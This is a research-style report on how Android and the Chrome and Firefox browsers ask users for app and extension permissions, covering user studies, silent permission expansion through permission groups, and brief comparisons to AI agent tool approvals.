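When Android listed an app's permissions before installation, fewer than one user in five looked at the list, and hardly anyone understood it fully. Since 2015, Android has asked about sensitive permissions one at a time while the app is running. Users refuse about one request in six, often because they don't think the app needs the permission. But a single approval usually covers every later use, and apps collect much of their data when the user isn't looking.

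### What users saw and what they could refuse

Up to Android 5.1, users had to accept a list of an app's permissions before installing the app. In Google's store, the first page showed a description, reviews and screenshots. Pressing "Download" opened a second page with the permissions, grouped under large headings such as "Services that cost you money". Smaller labels, such as "Directly call phone numbers", described each permission, and tapping one opened a longer explanation. The user could only accept the whole list or cancel, so someone who didn't want a parking app to read their contacts had to do without the app.

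Android 6.0, which Google released in October 2015, introduced runtime permissions. A newly installed app starts without access to data and features such as the camera, contacts or location, and has to request it while running. Android then shows a box with the app's name, the kind of access requested, and buttons to allow or deny it. The user can allow one request, refuse another, and change either answer later in the phone's settings.

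App developers can't edit the permission box (Hong, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021, *The Design of the User Interfaces for Privacy Enhancements for Android*), but they choose when it appears and whether to show an explanation of their own. Some older apps kept the install-time list until late 2018, when Google required runtime permissions for all new apps and updates.

### Few people read the list

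Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, tested whether users looked at the install-time permission list and understood it. They surveyed 308 Android users, then watched 25 others install apps on their own phones. To avoid influencing these 25, they said the study was about how people choose apps and didn't mention security.

In the survey, 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. Of the 24 people in the observed group, four (17%) looked, ten didn't look but knew that the page listed permissions, and ten had never noticed them. With only 24 people, the true share could be anywhere from 5% to 37%, but two very different methods gave almost the same figure, which makes it more believable. Three of the ten who knew about the permissions said they had stopped reading them. About 90% of apps requested permissions at the time, so Felt and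 colleagues suspected warning fatigue, a form of what this report calls approval fatigue.

Survey respondents answered three multiple-choice questions about what particular permissions allow, and only eight of 302 (2.6%) got all three right. An answer counted as right only if it included every correct option and no wrong ones, and about half of all answers included at least one correct option. People often had a rough idea of a permission but misjudged its limits. The large headings contributed to this. When asked about the permission to make phone calls, which appeared under "Services that cost you money", 30 people correctly said it let an app place calls, and 27 thought it let the app charge their credit card.

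People also couldn't tell from the list what an app was unable to do. When the researchers asked the 25 participants whether a particular app on their phone could send text messages without their knowledge, only nine answered correctly, no better than guessing. One of those who got it wrong had some experience writing Android apps and assumed that other permissions on the list included texting. A user can tell from the list that an app can't do something only if they know that it requires a separate permission, and Android 2.2 had 134 permissions.

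People also overstate how careful they are. In the survey, 56.7% said they had decided not to install an app because of its permissions, but only five of the 25 people interviewed in person could give details of such a decision. *Bayesian Evaluation of User App Choices in the Presence of Risk Communication* (Momenzadeh, Gopavaram and colleagues, 2020) found a wider gap when 60 people chose apps on tablets from a working imitation of Google's store. Afterwards, 79.6% said they had refused an app over its permissions in real life. In the experiment, this happened once, and people checked the permissions before only 7% of installations.

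That experiment may make people look more careless than they are. The tablets belonged to the researchers, so participants had less to lose, and the store showed a padlock rating for each app's privacy, which could have made the full list seem unnecessary. The ratings did shift choices towards less risky apps overall, so at least some people cared about privacy when the information was easy to use.

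Google originally asked at installation because it worried that too many prompts would train people to approve everything. Felt and colleagues pointed out that most users were dismissing the install-time list anyway. Even so, they advised against letting users decide on each permission separately until people understood permissions better. Android 6.0 gave users that choice three years later.

### How often apps used what they had

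To learn what people would have refused if they had been paying attention, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015), in *Android Permissions Remystified*, asked people about specific things their apps had done. They gave 36 people phones with a modified version of Android 4.1 that recorded every time an app used a permission. The participants used these as their main phones for a week.

The phones logged 27 million permission checks, or more than 100,000 per person per day. In 75% of cases the app was not visible and gave no other sign that it was running, and in 60% the screen was off. Many checks were trivial, such as an app repeatedly checking for an internet connection, so the researchers focused on 12 permissions that earlier work had recommended for runtime prompts, mostly involving location, text messages and browser history. Apps used these permissions to access sensitive data about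 5,100 times per person per day, or once every 17 seconds, which is too often for anyone to answer a prompt each time.

To find out which of these accesses people objected to, the researchers had the phones occasionally take a screenshot when an app used one of the 12 permissions. At the end of the week, participants looked at their own screenshots, learned what the app had accessed, and said whether they would have blocked it. They would have blocked 149 of 423 accesses (35%), and 30 of the 36 participants would have blocked at least one. They objected to about half of the 149 because the access seemed irrelevant to what the app did, and to about a third because the data was too private. People objected to 29% of accesses when the app was visible and 43% when it wasn't.

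The 35% measures stated preference and probably overstates how often people would refuse in practice. Participants lost nothing by objecting, whereas a real refusal can stop a feature from working. They may also have been wrong about what an app needed. The researchers chose the screenshots to cover a wide variety of apps and permissions, so the figure doesn't mean that people objected to 35% of everything their apps did.

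### Why one answer may not fit every use

Wijesekera and colleagues explain these objections with contextual integrity, a theory of privacy developed by Helen Nissenbaum. According to the theory, whether sharing information is appropriate depends on the norms of the situation. You expect a map app to read your location while you are looking for a street, but you might object if it used the same permission at night with the screen off.

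A prompt at first use doesn't distinguish between these situations. iPhones already asked this way, and Wijesekera and colleagues argued that it was a poor model because someone might approve a request that makes sense at the time without realizing that the app will keep using the permission in other situations. Android adopted the same approach later that year. Its rules make this mistake more likely. An app can't ask for a permission while running in the background, so the user always answers with the app open, when the request is most likely to seem reasonable.

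The researchers also tested whether software could predict which accesses a person would object to. With the screen on, the best model used who the person was, which app it was, and whether the app was visible. Adding the type of permission didn't improve it. Given one access that a participant would have blocked and one that the same participant would have allowed, their classifier could tell which was which about 70% of the time with the screen on and 80% with it off, compared with 50% for guessing. Participants' scores on general privacy questionnaires didn't predict their objections, so the researchers concluded that a system would have to learn from each user's own decisions.

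The same group tried this in 2017 with 131 people. Their system took the situation into account and asked again only when a person's answer seemed likely to change. *Exploring decision making with Android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys* (Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues, 2017) reports that the system predicted people's preferences far more accurately than asking once at first use. This is the most direct evidence that a person's first answer doesn't reliably predict what they want later.

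A choice between allowing and denying may also be too crude. *SmarPer* (2017) describes a system that learned people's decisions from context and gave them a third option, letting the app have only partial information. People chose this option for almost a third of their decisions.

An agent's tools raise the same problem. A user who approves "search mail" while looking for a receipt knows what the search is for, but a permanent approval also covers the agent's later searches for other tasks.

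### How people answer real prompts

Bonné and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, studied 157 people in the United States who used their own phones with Android 6.0 or later. For six weeks, an app on each phone recorded permission decisions and immediately asked the reasons for many of them. Participants refused 16% of requests, and about half of them refused at least one.

*A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement with Android* (Cao, Xia and colleagues, 2021) used a similar method with 1,719 people in ten countries and regions. Each person took part for 30 days. Together they made about 36,000 decisions and refused 16.7% of requests. They refused microphone requests most often, at 30%. Apps requested location and storage most, and participants refused 15% of location requests and 12% of storage requests.

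These are records of real decisions, so they don't depend on people's memory or on what they say they would do. The reasons are self-reported, but people gave them within moments of deciding. Some of the most common were the same in both studies:

| Reason | Bonné and colleagues | Cao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Refused:** the app shouldn't need this | 41% | 23% |
| **Refused:** I can always grant it later | 40% | 27% |
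| **Refused:** I don't use that feature | 35% | 25% |
| **Allowed:** I want a feature that needs it | 68% | 37% |
| **Allowed:** I trust the developer | 32% | 23% |
| **Allowed:** the app won't work otherwise | 24% | 25% |

People could give several reasons in the first study, so its percentages add up to more than 100%. In both studies, many answers were about what the app does and whether it needs the permission to do it. Cao and colleagues also found that participants refused 26.9% of the requests they said they hadn't expected and 12.2% of those they said they had expected. This suggests that asking during use helps people judge whether a request makes sense.

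The refusal rate is about half the 35% of accesses that people objected to in the 2015 study. Bonné and colleagues suggest that users may have become more comfortable with granting permissions, but the two figures measure different things. The refusal rate comes from real answers to first requests, while the 35% comes from hypothetical answers about all kinds of later uses, many of them in the background. Both runtime studies also required people to install an app that monitored their phone, which probably put off some of the people who refuse permissions most often.

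People sometimes approve requests they aren't happy with. Immediately after granting a permission, people in the first study said 10% of the time that they minded the app having it. At the end of the study, they were "not at all comfortable" with 29% of the access that Bonné and colleagues asked about. This doesn't show that people changed their minds, because the two questions were different. The final survey also covered apps from before the study and described the access more concretely. For example, it asked about an app seeing the user's photos, where the original prompt had asked about storage. So some of the discomfort probably came from people learning what they had agreed to.

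### Do explanations help people decide?

Cao and colleagues found that people refused 7.1% of requests when the app had explained why it wanted the permission, compared with 15.4% when it hadn't. A serious weakness of this comparison is that it leaves out 540 refusals the researchers identified in which users pressed "Not now" on an app's explanation, so Android's own prompt never appeared. The researchers excluded these on the grounds that only 15% of apps showed explanations.

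The omission greatly affects the refusal rate for explained requests. The 7.1% represents roughly 130 refusals among about 1,800 explanations that led to an Android prompt. Counting the other 540 explanations as refusals would raise the rate to about 28%, well above the rate for unexplained requests. This calculation is rough, since some people may have pressed "Not now" several times for the same request, but it means the study doesn't establish that explanations make people more willing to approve.

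*Explanation Beats Context* (Elbitar, Schilling and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which 473 people each tried four mock-up apps. The apps asked for a permission either at launch or when a feature needed it, with or without an explanation, and each person saw all four combinations. People said they would grant the permission 74% of the time when the app asked at launch without an explanation, and 92% of the time when it asked as the feature needed it and explained why. Explanations made a bigger difference than timing. They also made people feel better informed, especially when the app asked at launch.

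These were hypothetical choices about apps people didn't have, so the difference between the conditions is more informative than the percentages. When Elbitar and colleagues asked what the explanation had said, only 49% of the answers were correct, so it's also unclear how much people took in. The effect remained among people who had remembered at least one explanation, but a higher approval rate doesn't prove that people made better decisions.

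Developers could also use explanations to mislead users. The developer requesting the permission writes the explanation, but 37% of participants thought it came from the phone's operating system. Cao and colleagues cite an analysis of about 83,000 Android apps that found a significant proportion of the explanations stated the wrong purpose. Anyone designing a similar prompt for an agent's tools should therefore make clear who wrote the explanation and shouldn't treat it as evidence of what the tool does.

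### What runtime prompts left unsolved

Runtime permissions let people refuse one request without giving up the whole app, and nearly half of the participants in the first runtime study did so. Asking at runtime can also make the reason for a request clear, but only if the developer waits for the right moment. When Elbitar and colleagues ran thousands of popular apps automatically, 70% of the permission requests they found appeared at launch, and only 16% came with an explanation. The 70% is probably too high, because an automated test finds requests at launch more easily than those deeper in an app. But an app that asks for everything when it first opens differs little from the old list shown at installation, except that the user can refuse individual items.

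It's less clear whether runtime prompts reduced approval fatigue. People in the two field studies made fewer than one permission decision a day on average, so they faced few prompts. In the first study, about 10% of approvals were at least partly to make the prompt go away. People refused location requests less often than some others, and Bonné and colleagues suggest this may be because they had become used to them. Neither study measured whether people read the prompts, although the 2012 study had measured this for the install-time list.

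The similar overall refusal rates in the two studies, 16% and 16.7%, don't settle the question either. The first study included only people in the United States, and the Americans in the second refused 12% of requests. This lower rate could be a sign of growing fatigue, but could also come from differences in the apps or in how the researchers recruited people.

The biggest remaining problem is that an approval lasts. Hong and colleagues note that once an app has permission, it can use the data for several purposes, and that Android doesn't distinguish between the app's own code and code from other companies, such as advertising networks. Users can withdraw a permission in the settings, but such withdrawals made up only about 3% of permission decisions in the ten-country study. Tahaei, Abu-Salma and Rashid (2023), in *Stuck in the Permissions With You*, surveyed 309 Android and iPhone users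 in the UK, and 57.9% said they had never removed a permission they had granted. Some saw no reason to, while others didn't know how or had never thought about it.

Many people would prefer a more limited approval if they could choose it. Cao and colleagues asked participants after they granted a permission whether they would rather have granted it temporarily, and 24% of the time they said yes. Android 11 later introduced one-time permission for location, the microphone and the camera, and began automatically resetting permissions for unused apps. About 11% of the participants had phones with Android 10, which already let users limit location access to times when the app was in use. When these participants actually allowed an app to use their location, they chose the limited option two-thirds of the time.

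## What happens when an Android update asks for more?

If an updated app requests a sensitive permission from a group in which the user has already approved another, Android grants it without a prompt or notice. Otherwise, Android asks the user. Among apps with more than one recorded version, about one in six has added a permission that Android could grant without asking, though many of these additions gave the app little or no new power.

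### How permission groups work

Android originally held back any update that requested more permissions until the user approved it. In June 2014, as The Hacker News (2014) reported, Google changed its Play store so that automatic updates could add permissions from any group the user had already accepted. A permission group is a set of related permissions, such as those for reading, receiving and sending text messages. New Zealand's Office of the Privacy Commissioner pointed out that the camera and the microphone shared a group, so an update could give a photo app with camera access use of the microphone without Google Play asking the user again.

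Android 6.0 put the camera and the microphone in separate groups, but permissions were still granted by group. In Android 6 and 7, approving one permission immediately gave the app every other permission it had declared in that group. Google describes this as incorrect behaviour and fixed it for apps built for Android 8.0 or later, which get only the permissions they request. But once the user has approved one permission, Android grants these apps any later request in the same group without prompting the user.

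According to Google's *Permissions on Android*, permission groups exist to reduce the number of dialogs when an app requests closely related permissions. In the same document, Google warns developers that permissions can move between groups without notice.

### From reading texts to sending them

*Silent Consent, Persistent Risk* (Akanji, Egele and Stringhini, 2026) gives the example of an app that reads text messages to pick out login codes. The user approves access to texts because it saves typing. Months later, the developer releases an update that also declares the permission to send texts, and the phone installs it automatically. When the app requests the new permission, Android grants it because the user has already approved another permission in the SMS group.

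If the developer has sold the app or an attacker has taken it over, the app can now send messages to premium-rate numbers at the user's expense. The phone's settings look the same, because the group has only one switch and it was already on. A user who notices can turn that switch off, but then the app can't read login codes either. The mail connector that gains "send message" under a token that already allows sending has the same problem.

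This case is less likely on Google's store today. Google no longer accepts account verification as a reason to read texts, because Android can pass a login code to an app without any permission. But apps for payments by text message can still qualify to both read and send texts, and other stores don't have to follow Google's rules. According to Google's *Behavior changes*, Android 17 will withhold texts containing login codes for three hours from most apps built for that version. This delay protects the codes but doesn't change the rule about groups.

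### How many apps gain permissions this way?

Akanji and colleagues analysed 19.3 million app packages, the installable files of individual app versions, from 2013 to 2025. The packages came from AndroZoo, a research archive of apps from Google Play and other stores. For the 2.24 million apps with at least two versions, the researchers compared the permissions each version declared with those in the next. They flagged a new permission if the earlier version had already declared another in the same group, and found at least one such addition in 381,026 apps (17.0%).

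To check that current phones grant such additions, they built pairs of test apps for each of the nine groups they studied. The first version requested one permission, which the researchers approved, and the update requested another from the same group. Android 16 granted the second permission in all nine groups without showing a dialog or notification.

One test per group doesn't cover every combination. Google's *Request background location* explains that since Android 11, users have to turn on background location themselves on a settings page. Akanji and colleagues recorded 68,790 additions of that permission, which newer phones would not have granted silently.

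A bigger qualification is that most of the additions mattered little. The researchers counted 928,452 in total, and 73% were in the storage group. Some of the most common additions, and a few of the more serious ones, were:

| Permission already declared | Permission added | Count | New power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write to storage | Read storage | 177,685 | None, since writing already included reading |
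| Read or write storage | Read images, video or audio | 386,890 | Little, since the old permission covered these files |
| Precise location | Approximate location | 47,818 | None |
| Read the phone's status | Make calls | 26,430 | The app can place calls |
| Read or receive texts | Send texts | 2,293 | The app can send texts |

The second row mostly reflects changes Google made to Android. Android 13 replaced the old permission to read storage with separate ones for images, video and audio, so developers had to add these to keep the access their apps already had. Datalogic's *Implications of New Granular Permissions for file access in shared storage*, a device maker's guide, confirms that apps holding the old permission received the new ones automatically. The first three rows make up about two-thirds of all recorded additions.

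The total of 928,452 is probably also too high. Additions of the images permission are almost equally common among apps that could read storage and apps that could write to it, which suggests that many apps held both permissions and were counted twice. This doesn't affect the 17%, which counts each app once. The group totals imply that only between 4.3% and 7.8% of multi-version apps gained anything outside the storage group. That range is a better guide to how often silent expansion might matter, though it still includes the redundant location permissions.

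The 17% figure has other weaknesses. The researchers could see which permissions an app declared, but not whether the user had approved the first one, and a user who had refused it would still get a prompt. For 22.77% of the expanding apps, the two versions came from different stores, so they may be regional variants rather than successive updates on the same phone. But the pattern also appears among apps collected only from Google Play, so mixed sources don't fully explain it.

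It is unclear whether silent expansion is becoming rarer. The researchers' yearly counts of expanding apps peak at about 22,000 around 2016 and fall to between 500 and 2,700 a year from 2022 to 2024. But even 13 years at that peak would total only 286,000 apps, well short of the total of 381,026. The yearly counts must therefore leave out many apps, and the decline may partly reflect which ones are missing.

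### What apps did with the extra permissions

Calciati, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2020) had already studied the same mechanism in 2.87 million app packages in *Automatically Granted Permissions in Android apps*. They found that about 17% of apps from ApkPure, an independent app store, and about 7% of apps from AndroZoo had silently gained permissions.

The two 17% figures match largely by coincidence. Akanji and colleagues used apps from AndroZoo, where the 2020 study's figure was 7%. The difference between 7% and 17% isn't good evidence of growth, because the 2020 study took only Google Play apps from AndroZoo, left out apps built for versions before Android 6, and came before the new media permissions. The 2020 figures also appear to include redundant additions. In 39,737 of the AndroZoo apps, the developer added permission to read storage that the app could already write to, and only 55,442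 apps had any silent addition.

Besides counting declared permissions, Calciati and colleagues searched the apps' code for functions that need the added permissions and checked whether the apps could reach those functions when running. Apps could use at least 56% of the permissions they had silently gained. The share was 74% for precise location and 75% for reading texts. They then ran 400 app packages by hand and watched their network traffic. At least 12% sent out the user's exact location, which they had silently gained permission to access. Calciati and colleagues examined the most suspicious apps more closely and found worse behavior in some.

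A children's quiz called "Good Habit" requested permission to see the accounts on the phone in its version from 9 August 2016. Two days later, an update added permission to read contacts, which is in the same group, and the app began sending the whole contact list to a server as soon as it started. A keyboard app with over 100 million installations had permission to read the phone's status, which can be useful for closing the keyboard when a call comes in. An update added access to the call history, and the researchers saw the app send that history to a server, although only from a screen that they had to open by unusual means.

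These cases prove that developers have used silent grants to take private data, but not how often. The apps that leaked precise location disclosed the collection in their privacy policies, so their developers may have considered it legitimate. Calciati and colleagues judged that none of those apps needed such an exact location.

### Is silent expansion a sign of malware?

Asking for more permissions is only weakly associated with malware. Akanji and colleagues looked up the apps on VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus programs, and classed an app as malware if at least 20 programs had flagged any version. By this standard, 1.63% of the apps that asked for more permissions were malware, compared with about 1.2% of the rest. The odds of having asked for more were therefore 35% higher for malware (an odds ratio of 1.35). Stricter and looser definitions of malware gave odds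 ratios between 1.24 and 2.67.

Malware also tends to request more permissions, and an app with permissions in many groups has more opportunities to add another. The researchers therefore sorted the apps into four groups by the number of permissions they declared and compared malware with other apps in the same group. The combined odds ratio fell to 1.05, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.02 to 1.08.

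The 1.05 averages two opposite patterns. Among apps with 24 or more permissions, the odds ratio was 2.06. In the other three groups it was 0.93, 0.78 and 0.70, so malware was less likely than ordinary apps to expand its permissions. The 2.06 may partly reflect the number of permissions, since the top group has no upper limit and malware may be concentrated among the apps with the most permissions.

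Malware was much more common among apps that gained permissions in certain groups. Antivirus programs had flagged 72.6% of the apps that silently gained an SMS permission and 54.3% of those that gained a call-log permission. This may have more to do with which apps request access to texts and calls than with how they got it. Still, it suggests that a platform should pay more attention to which permissions an app gains than to whether it gains any, since warnings about every expanding app would nearly always be about ordinary ones.

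### Why Google's changes haven't stopped it

Google has repeatedly changed which permissions belong to which group. In 2018, Android 9 moved the call-log permissions out of the phone group into their own group, so the keyboard app would have to ask before reading the call history. That October, Google also restricted SMS and call-log permissions on its store, mostly to apps the user has chosen as the default for texts, calls or the phone's assistant. Akanji and colleagues counted 80% fewer silent additions in these two groups in 2020 than in 2017. The two changes came so close together that it's hard to tell which helped more, and the gaps in the yearly data affect this comparison too.

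The new media permissions of 2022 had less effect. Android 13 lets an app request only images, and the prompt reflects this, but images and video remain in the same group, so an app with access to images can add video in an update without a prompt. The settings page has a single switch for both, so a user can't withdraw one and keep the other. Likewise, according to Google's *Request permission to access nearby Wi-Fi devices*, users can't turn off Wi-Fi access in the nearby devices group and leave Bluetooth on.

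Google can also enlarge a permission group after people have approved it. Android 17 adds a permission to the nearby-devices group that lets apps reach other devices on the user's home or office network. Google's *Local network permission* explains that someone who has already granted an app Bluetooth access won't get another prompt. The change is still an improvement overall, because any app with internet access could previously reach those devices without asking. But someone who let an app connect to their headphones could be giving it access to their printer and security camera without knowingly agreeing to it.

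Android 11 added one-time permissions in 2020. They last only for the current use of the app, which has to ask again next time. But they cover only location, the microphone and the camera. In the Android 6 list, the microphone and camera groups had just one permission each, so an app that already had it could gain nothing more from the group. The groups where silent expansion can do the most harm, such as texts and contacts, have no one-time option.

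Android 11 automatically resets the permissions of unused apps. This has the same effect as a user choosing "Deny" in the settings, so an app has to ask again if the user returns to it. Google (2021) announced that it would extend the feature to phones with Android 6 to 10, starting that December. 9to5Google reports that a reset happens only after at least three months without use. An app that someone opens every week therefore keeps its permissions indefinitely, including any it adds later.

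The most thorough remedy is to avoid lasting approvals. With Android's photo and contact pickers, the user selects particular items and the app receives only those, so a later update has no group approval to build on. Google's *Permissions and APIs that Access Sensitive Information* announces that apps on Google Play will have to use the contact picker from January 2027 unless they need broad access to contacts.

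### How many more notices would there be?

Google groups permissions to spare people too many prompts. To find out what it would take to tell users about permissions that updates add silently, Akanji and colleagues built an app that does so without any change to Android. It records the permissions each app declares, compares them with the new list after every update, and notifies the user if the updated app has gained a permission in a group it already had access to. The notification names the new permission and links to the app's settings.

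The researchers ran it for 96 days on one phone with 214 apps. It reported 23 silent additions in 13 apps, or about one notification every four days. Three of those apps had more than a billion installations each. The researchers estimated that if every app gained one permission a year, someone with 80 apps would receive about 1.5 notifications a week, and someone with 365 apps would receive one a day.

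This assumption is pessimistic, since 83% of the apps in their own data never expanded. At the rate observed on the test phone, a person with 80 apps would get a notification about every 11 days. People in the ten-country study of runtime prompts made about 0.7 permission decisions a day, so the notifications would add roughly 13% to that, or less if the app ignored additions that give no new power.

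This evidence suggests that reducing prompts is a good reason to combine permissions that an app requests together, but not to add another months later without telling the user. However, it comes from one phone, a very small sample, and shows only how many notifications appear. Nobody measured whether people would read them, and the record of Android's install-time list gives little reason to expect they would. A user who did read one could refuse the new permission only by switching off the whole group.

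Android could instead ask when the app first tries to use the added permission, as it already does for a new group. Calciati and colleagues note that when Android asked for permissions at install time, users either approved additions without much thought or stayed on an old version of the app. Runtime permissions remove that reason to stay on an old version, because the update installs either way and the user can refuse just the new request. Developers may like this less, since Google warns them that every extra request makes it more likely that the user will deny at least one.

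## What happens when a browser extension asks for more?

If an updated Chrome extension needs a permission that carries a new warning, Chrome turns the extension off until the user accepts. Firefox usually holds back the update and keeps the old version running. Users get a chance to refuse, which they don't get when an Android update adds a permission from a group they have already approved. But neither browser asks about every new power, and developers can avoid later prompts by requesting broad access from the start.

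### Chrome's rule, step by step

An extension's manifest can request access to browser functions, such as history or downloads, and to specific websites or all of them. Chromium's *Extension Permissions*, a technical guide from the open-source project on which Google builds Chrome, explains that the browser stores two sets of permissions for each extension. The granted set holds every permission the user has ever approved and not revoked, and the active set holds the permissions the extension has now.

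When a new version arrives, Chrome in effect follows these steps:

1. List the permissions that the new version requires, leaving out optional ones.
2. Find the warnings that go with them, such as "Read and change your bookmarks".
3. Compare these with the warnings for the granted set.
4. If the user has already accepted warnings that cover them all, keep the extension running with its new permissions.
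5. Otherwise, disable the extension and notify the user, who can accept the new permissions and turn it back on.

Because Chrome checks the granted set and not the active one, two people with the same extension can get different treatment. Chromium's guide gives the case of a permission that version 1 requires, version 2 drops and version 3 requires again. If the permission is for browsing history, this happens:

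| Version | User who installed version 1 | User who installed version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 requires history | Granted and active | Not yet a user |
| 2 doesn't require it | Granted but not active | Not granted |
| 3 requires it again | Active again, no question | Chrome disables the extension and asks |

An extension can use only the permissions in its current manifest, so version 2 can't read anyone's history. The early user approved history access once, which is some reason for Chrome not to ask again. But that approval may be years old, and the user may have given it for a feature that no longer exists, or to a developer who has since sold the extension.

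### What gets through without a question

Chrome's developers try to show as few warnings as they can while keeping them accurate. Some permissions have no warning, so an update can add them without alerting the user. Google's *Permissions list* shows no warning for `storage`, which lets an extension save its own data, or for `scripting`, which lets it insert code into web pages.

A permission that triggers no warning can still matter if the extension also has access to many sites. The `cookies` permission lets an extension read cookies, the small files that websites use to keep people signed in, for any site it can access. Google's *Declare permissions and warn users*, an older guide, omits it from its table of warnings, and Mozilla's *Requesting the right permissions* lists it among the permissions that Firefox doesn't mention to users. *Towards Browser Controls to Protect Cookies from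 Malicious Extensions* (2024) surveyed the Chrome and Firefox stores and found that 54.8% of extensions with this permission could read every cookie in the browser. Users who let an extension read and change data on all websites have accepted a warning broad enough to cover this, but may not have realized that the data included their sign-in cookies.

Chrome also omits a warning when a broader one covers it. An extension that can read the user's history can add permission to see the most visited sites without prompting the user again, since the history already contains them. An extension with access to all of google.com can likewise add maps.google.com. These additions give the extension little or no new power, much like the redundant storage permissions in the Android data.

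Other additions matter more. Google's older guide lists the same warning, "Read and change all your data on the websites you visit", for access to all websites, capturing a tab's contents, and controlling the browser's proxy, which can route web traffic through another server. Since Chrome compares warnings, an extension that already has access to all websites should be able to add either of the other two permissions without being disabled. In the 2024 survey, 35.2% of extensions requested broad site access, so this gap potentially affects about a third of them.

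A user can also approve more than the extension requested. Chrome lets people control which sites an extension runs on, and someone who wants to allow it on google.com/maps may end up approving all of google.com. Chrome doesn't give the extension the extra access immediately, but if the extension later requests access to another part of google.com, Chrome grants it automatically. Chrome's developers chose this partly to keep the controls simple.

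### Optional permissions

An update that adds an optional permission never disables the extension, because the extension has to request that permission while running, in response to a user action such as clicking a button. Chrome then shows a prompt if the permission carries a warning the user hasn't already accepted.

This is close to Android's runtime permissions and has the same weakness, which is that one approval lasts. Google recommends that an extension give up an optional permission when it has finished with it, which limits the damage if someone exploits a flaw in the extension while it doesn't have the permission. But the permission stays in the granted set, so the extension can usually take it back later without asking the user again.

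Some permissions can't be optional. In Chrome these include location, control of the proxy, and the debugger, which gives an extension deep access to web pages. A developer who adds one of them to an existing extension has to make it required, and Chrome may then disable the extension for its users.

### What it costs to turn an extension off

A small mistake can get an extension disabled under Chrome's rule. In *My extension is getting disabled when I do an update*, a 2025 forum thread, the developer Idrees complained that Chrome had disabled an extension for all its users even though the update asked for nothing new. Google's Oliver Dunk replied that the update had added `http://localhost:3000/*`, an address on the user's own computer that developers commonly use for testing. Idrees conceded that the team might have left it in by accident. In *Manifest 3 Permissions on Update*, a 2023 thread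 started by Flo, Dunk said the logic was complex and had edge cases, and he advised developers to always test an update first.

A quick correction may not bring the users back. GrungeL (2023), in *Questions about disabled users and Chrome Store stats*, described changing a subdomain by accident and immediately republishing the old version. Another forum member explained that this removes the request for new permissions but leaves the extension disabled, so users no longer see the prompt that might have led them to turn it back on. This explanation may be incomplete, because the number of disabled users in GrungeL's report fell to a quarter of its earlier level by the next day and nobody could say why.

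When an update asks for more permissions, users can lose an extension they depend on until they accept. *More permissions questions*, a thread on the forum of the password manager 1Password, is about an update that required permission to manage downloads and change privacy settings. One customer found that passwords no longer filled in, and pointed out that pasting them by hand made it harder to be sure they were going to the right website. 1Password had prepared an explanation of the new permissions, but users couldn't see it before accepting them, because the extension had to be running to display it and Chrome wouldn't start the extension until they accepted.

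When an extension asks for more permissions, Chrome's prompt gives users a real choice only if they can manage without the extension. Otherwise, they are under pressure to accept, whatever they think of the request.

### Firefox keeps the old version running

Firefox's developers considered copying Chrome. In *Display permission prompt for webextensions background updates*, a bug report by Swan, a designer argued for disabling the extension until the user agreed. The designer said that many people would otherwise stay on outdated versions or get repeated reminders, and that disabling would also remove extensions people didn't care about enough to click once. Swan, who was writing the code, objected that Firefox reopens the previous session's tabs as soon as it starts, so if it had just disabled an extension that blocks trackers or scripts, those pages would load without protection. Other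 participants agreed, and one called an outdated version "the lesser of two evils".

Firefox still generally asks the user before it installs an update with additional permissions, according to Mozilla's current guide. If the user declines, the previous version stays installed and usable. The designers intended a refusal to apply only to the version the user declined, so Firefox would ask again at the next update.

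The designer was right to worry about outdated versions. Mozilla acknowledged in *Extensions in Firefox 77* (2020) that repeated prompts could overwhelm users and that people who missed or refused one could be left "stranded" on an old version. An old version may lack security fixes, so a user who refuses a new permission may remain exposed to a known flaw. Mozilla responded by making more permissions optional and encouraging developers to request them when a feature needs them.

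Firefox's permission prompts also used to discourage developers from giving up access they didn't need, because reducing an extension's access could trigger a prompt. Palant (2017), in *Revisiting permission prompt for Firefox extensions*, described replacing an extension's access to all websites with a list of specific domains, 193 of them Google's. A test version of Firefox treated the list as new permissions, and a user left an angry review. Palant considered restoring access to all websites before the prompt reached most users. *Extensions shouldn't prompt for new permissions that are included in existing permissions*, a bug report by bennettcyphers, shows that Firefox 58 fixed this kind of error.

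Firefox is probably stricter than Chrome about permissions that disappear and return. The code in Swan's report compared an update with the installed version, not with everything the user had ever approved. *Cannot revoke host permission that had been removed from manifest.json*, a 2026 bug report by robwu, notes that Firefox has code to drop obsolete permissions when an extension updates. A user in the three-version example should therefore be asked to approve the permission at version 3, however early they installed the extension.

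Extensions in Manifest V3, the newer extension format, are an exception. If an update to one of these requests access to more websites, Firefox doesn't show the request to the user, according to Mozilla's *host_permissions*. Firefox apparently doesn't grant the access either, as a developer says in Coleman's bug report *AddonManagerInternal._updatePromptHandler does not take into account whether the extension is force installed*. The user gets the new version, and the extension has to ask for the additional sites separately.

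This arrangement avoids the main drawback of both general rules, because users can refuse the new access without losing the extension or missing a security fix. But Mozilla doesn't seem to have deliberately adopted it as policy. In *Consider including origins in update prompt for mv3 extensions*, a developer who goes by zombie called updates "already a pain point" and left open whether Firefox should start asking about new sites before installing an update.

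Coleman's report also led to a change in how Firefox handles extensions that a company installs on its computers by policy. Since Firefox 138, updates to these extensions can add permissions without asking the employee. This is permission creep unless the company's administrators knew they were accepting future permissions as well as current ones.

### How one developer lost 50,000 users

*I lost 50,000 Chrome extension users after adding required permissions* is Samuel Maddock's warning to other developers. His extension supports a web app for watching videos together. The app needed to open two pop-up windows, and Chrome blocked one of them. The permission that would fix this, `contentSettings`, also covers websites' access to the camera, microphone and location. When Maddock made it a required permission, Chrome disabled the extension and listed everything the permission covers. The extension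 lost 50,000 users over a few days.

On an average day, about 700 people uninstalled it, so the update lost it as many users as it would normally lose in roughly 71 days. Maddock switched to an optional request that appears only when the feature needs it, but users kept leaving during the 12 hours Google took to approve the change.

Maddock thinks most of the 50,000 lost users had already stopped using the extension but never removed it, and the number doesn't establish that they read the warning and objected. Losing the extension was arguably good for those who no longer used it, because unused software with access to a browser is a risk with no benefit. Some of the 50,000 may have the extension disabled rather than removed, if the forum member who answered GrungeL is right that the store's statistics don't separate the two. Maddock doesn't give the total number of users, so the share lost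 is unknown. This is also only one extension, and its warning was unusually alarming.

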